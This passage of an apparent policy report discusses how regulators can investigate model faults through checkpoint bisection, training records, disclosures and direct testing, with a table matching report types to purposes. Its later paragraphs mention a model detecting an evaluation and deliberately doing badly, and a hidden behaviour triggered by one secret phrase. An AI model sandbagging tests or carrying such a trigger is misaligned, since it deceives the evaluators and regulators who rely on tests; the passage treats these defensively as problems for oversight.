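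If the fault persists, investigators can test saved checkpoints to find when it began. If it appears in every checkpoint after it begins, they can test the middle checkpoint, discard half the range and repeat. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten tests will identify the interval in which the fault began. They can then search the data from that interval, including any attempts and rewards from reinforcement learning.

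Finding a suspicious document doesn't prove that it caused the fault. To test whether it did, the investigators could return to the checkpoint before the interval and repeat the training without the document. They would need to know the architecture, the optimiser and its settings, and they would have to do several runs with different seeds because the behaviour might change by chance. A compute report would add little, though it might expose a training stage that the developer left out of its records.

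Developers have to start keeping this material before anything goes wrong. The *Safety & Security Chapter* warns that information about an incident is often scattered, and that developers may lose or overwrite it before they learn of the problem. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign the Code must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years. They must also report some incidents quickly, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected.

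The history may also need to cover the AI systems that helped build the model. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose AI's role in developing new models. An investigator would want to know if an AI agent chose the training examples or wrote the reward program.

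### Matching reports to purposes

In this table, "sufficient" means that a detailed and truthful report can answer the question on its own. "Helpful" means that it improves an answer that also needs other evidence, and "insufficient" means that it adds little.

| Purpose | Data disclosure | Architecture report | Compute report | Tests of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a developer used a work | Sufficient, if it identifies single works | Insufficient | Insufficient | Helpful, if the model reproduces the work |
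| Assign duties before training ends | Insufficient | Helpful | Sufficient for a compute threshold | Helpful, on checkpoints |
| Rule out dangerous biological knowledge | Helpful, if it documents the filtering | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Reuse safety tests for a new architecture | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Sufficient only for the risks they cover |
| Explain why a deployed model misbehaved | Helpful | Helpful | Insufficient | Helpful |

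### Testing the finished model

A regulator with a question about a model's behaviour can often avoid the dispute over data and architecture by testing the model directly. A test captures the combined effect of everything the developer did, including unreported steps. But good tests are hard to design. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP-Bio, nearly as much as their unfiltered model. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but a multiple-choice test still can't show whether someone could carry out a dangerous project with the model's help.

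A failed attempt to find an ability is also weak evidence that the ability is absent. O'Brien and colleagues note that their attacks set only a lower limit on the worst possible behaviour, because a different attack might have succeeded. The Code expects evaluators to try to bring out a model's full abilities, and suggests repeating tests under different conditions. Its definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately doing badly. Training records can't rule that out either, but they might show that training had rewarded such behaviour.

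Testing with random prompts can also miss rare behaviour. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 random prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. At a million similar requests a day, the model could give up to 1,000 dangerous answers. Random prompts would probably never trigger a behaviour that depends on one secret phrase, however many were tried, but a search of the training data might find the phrase.
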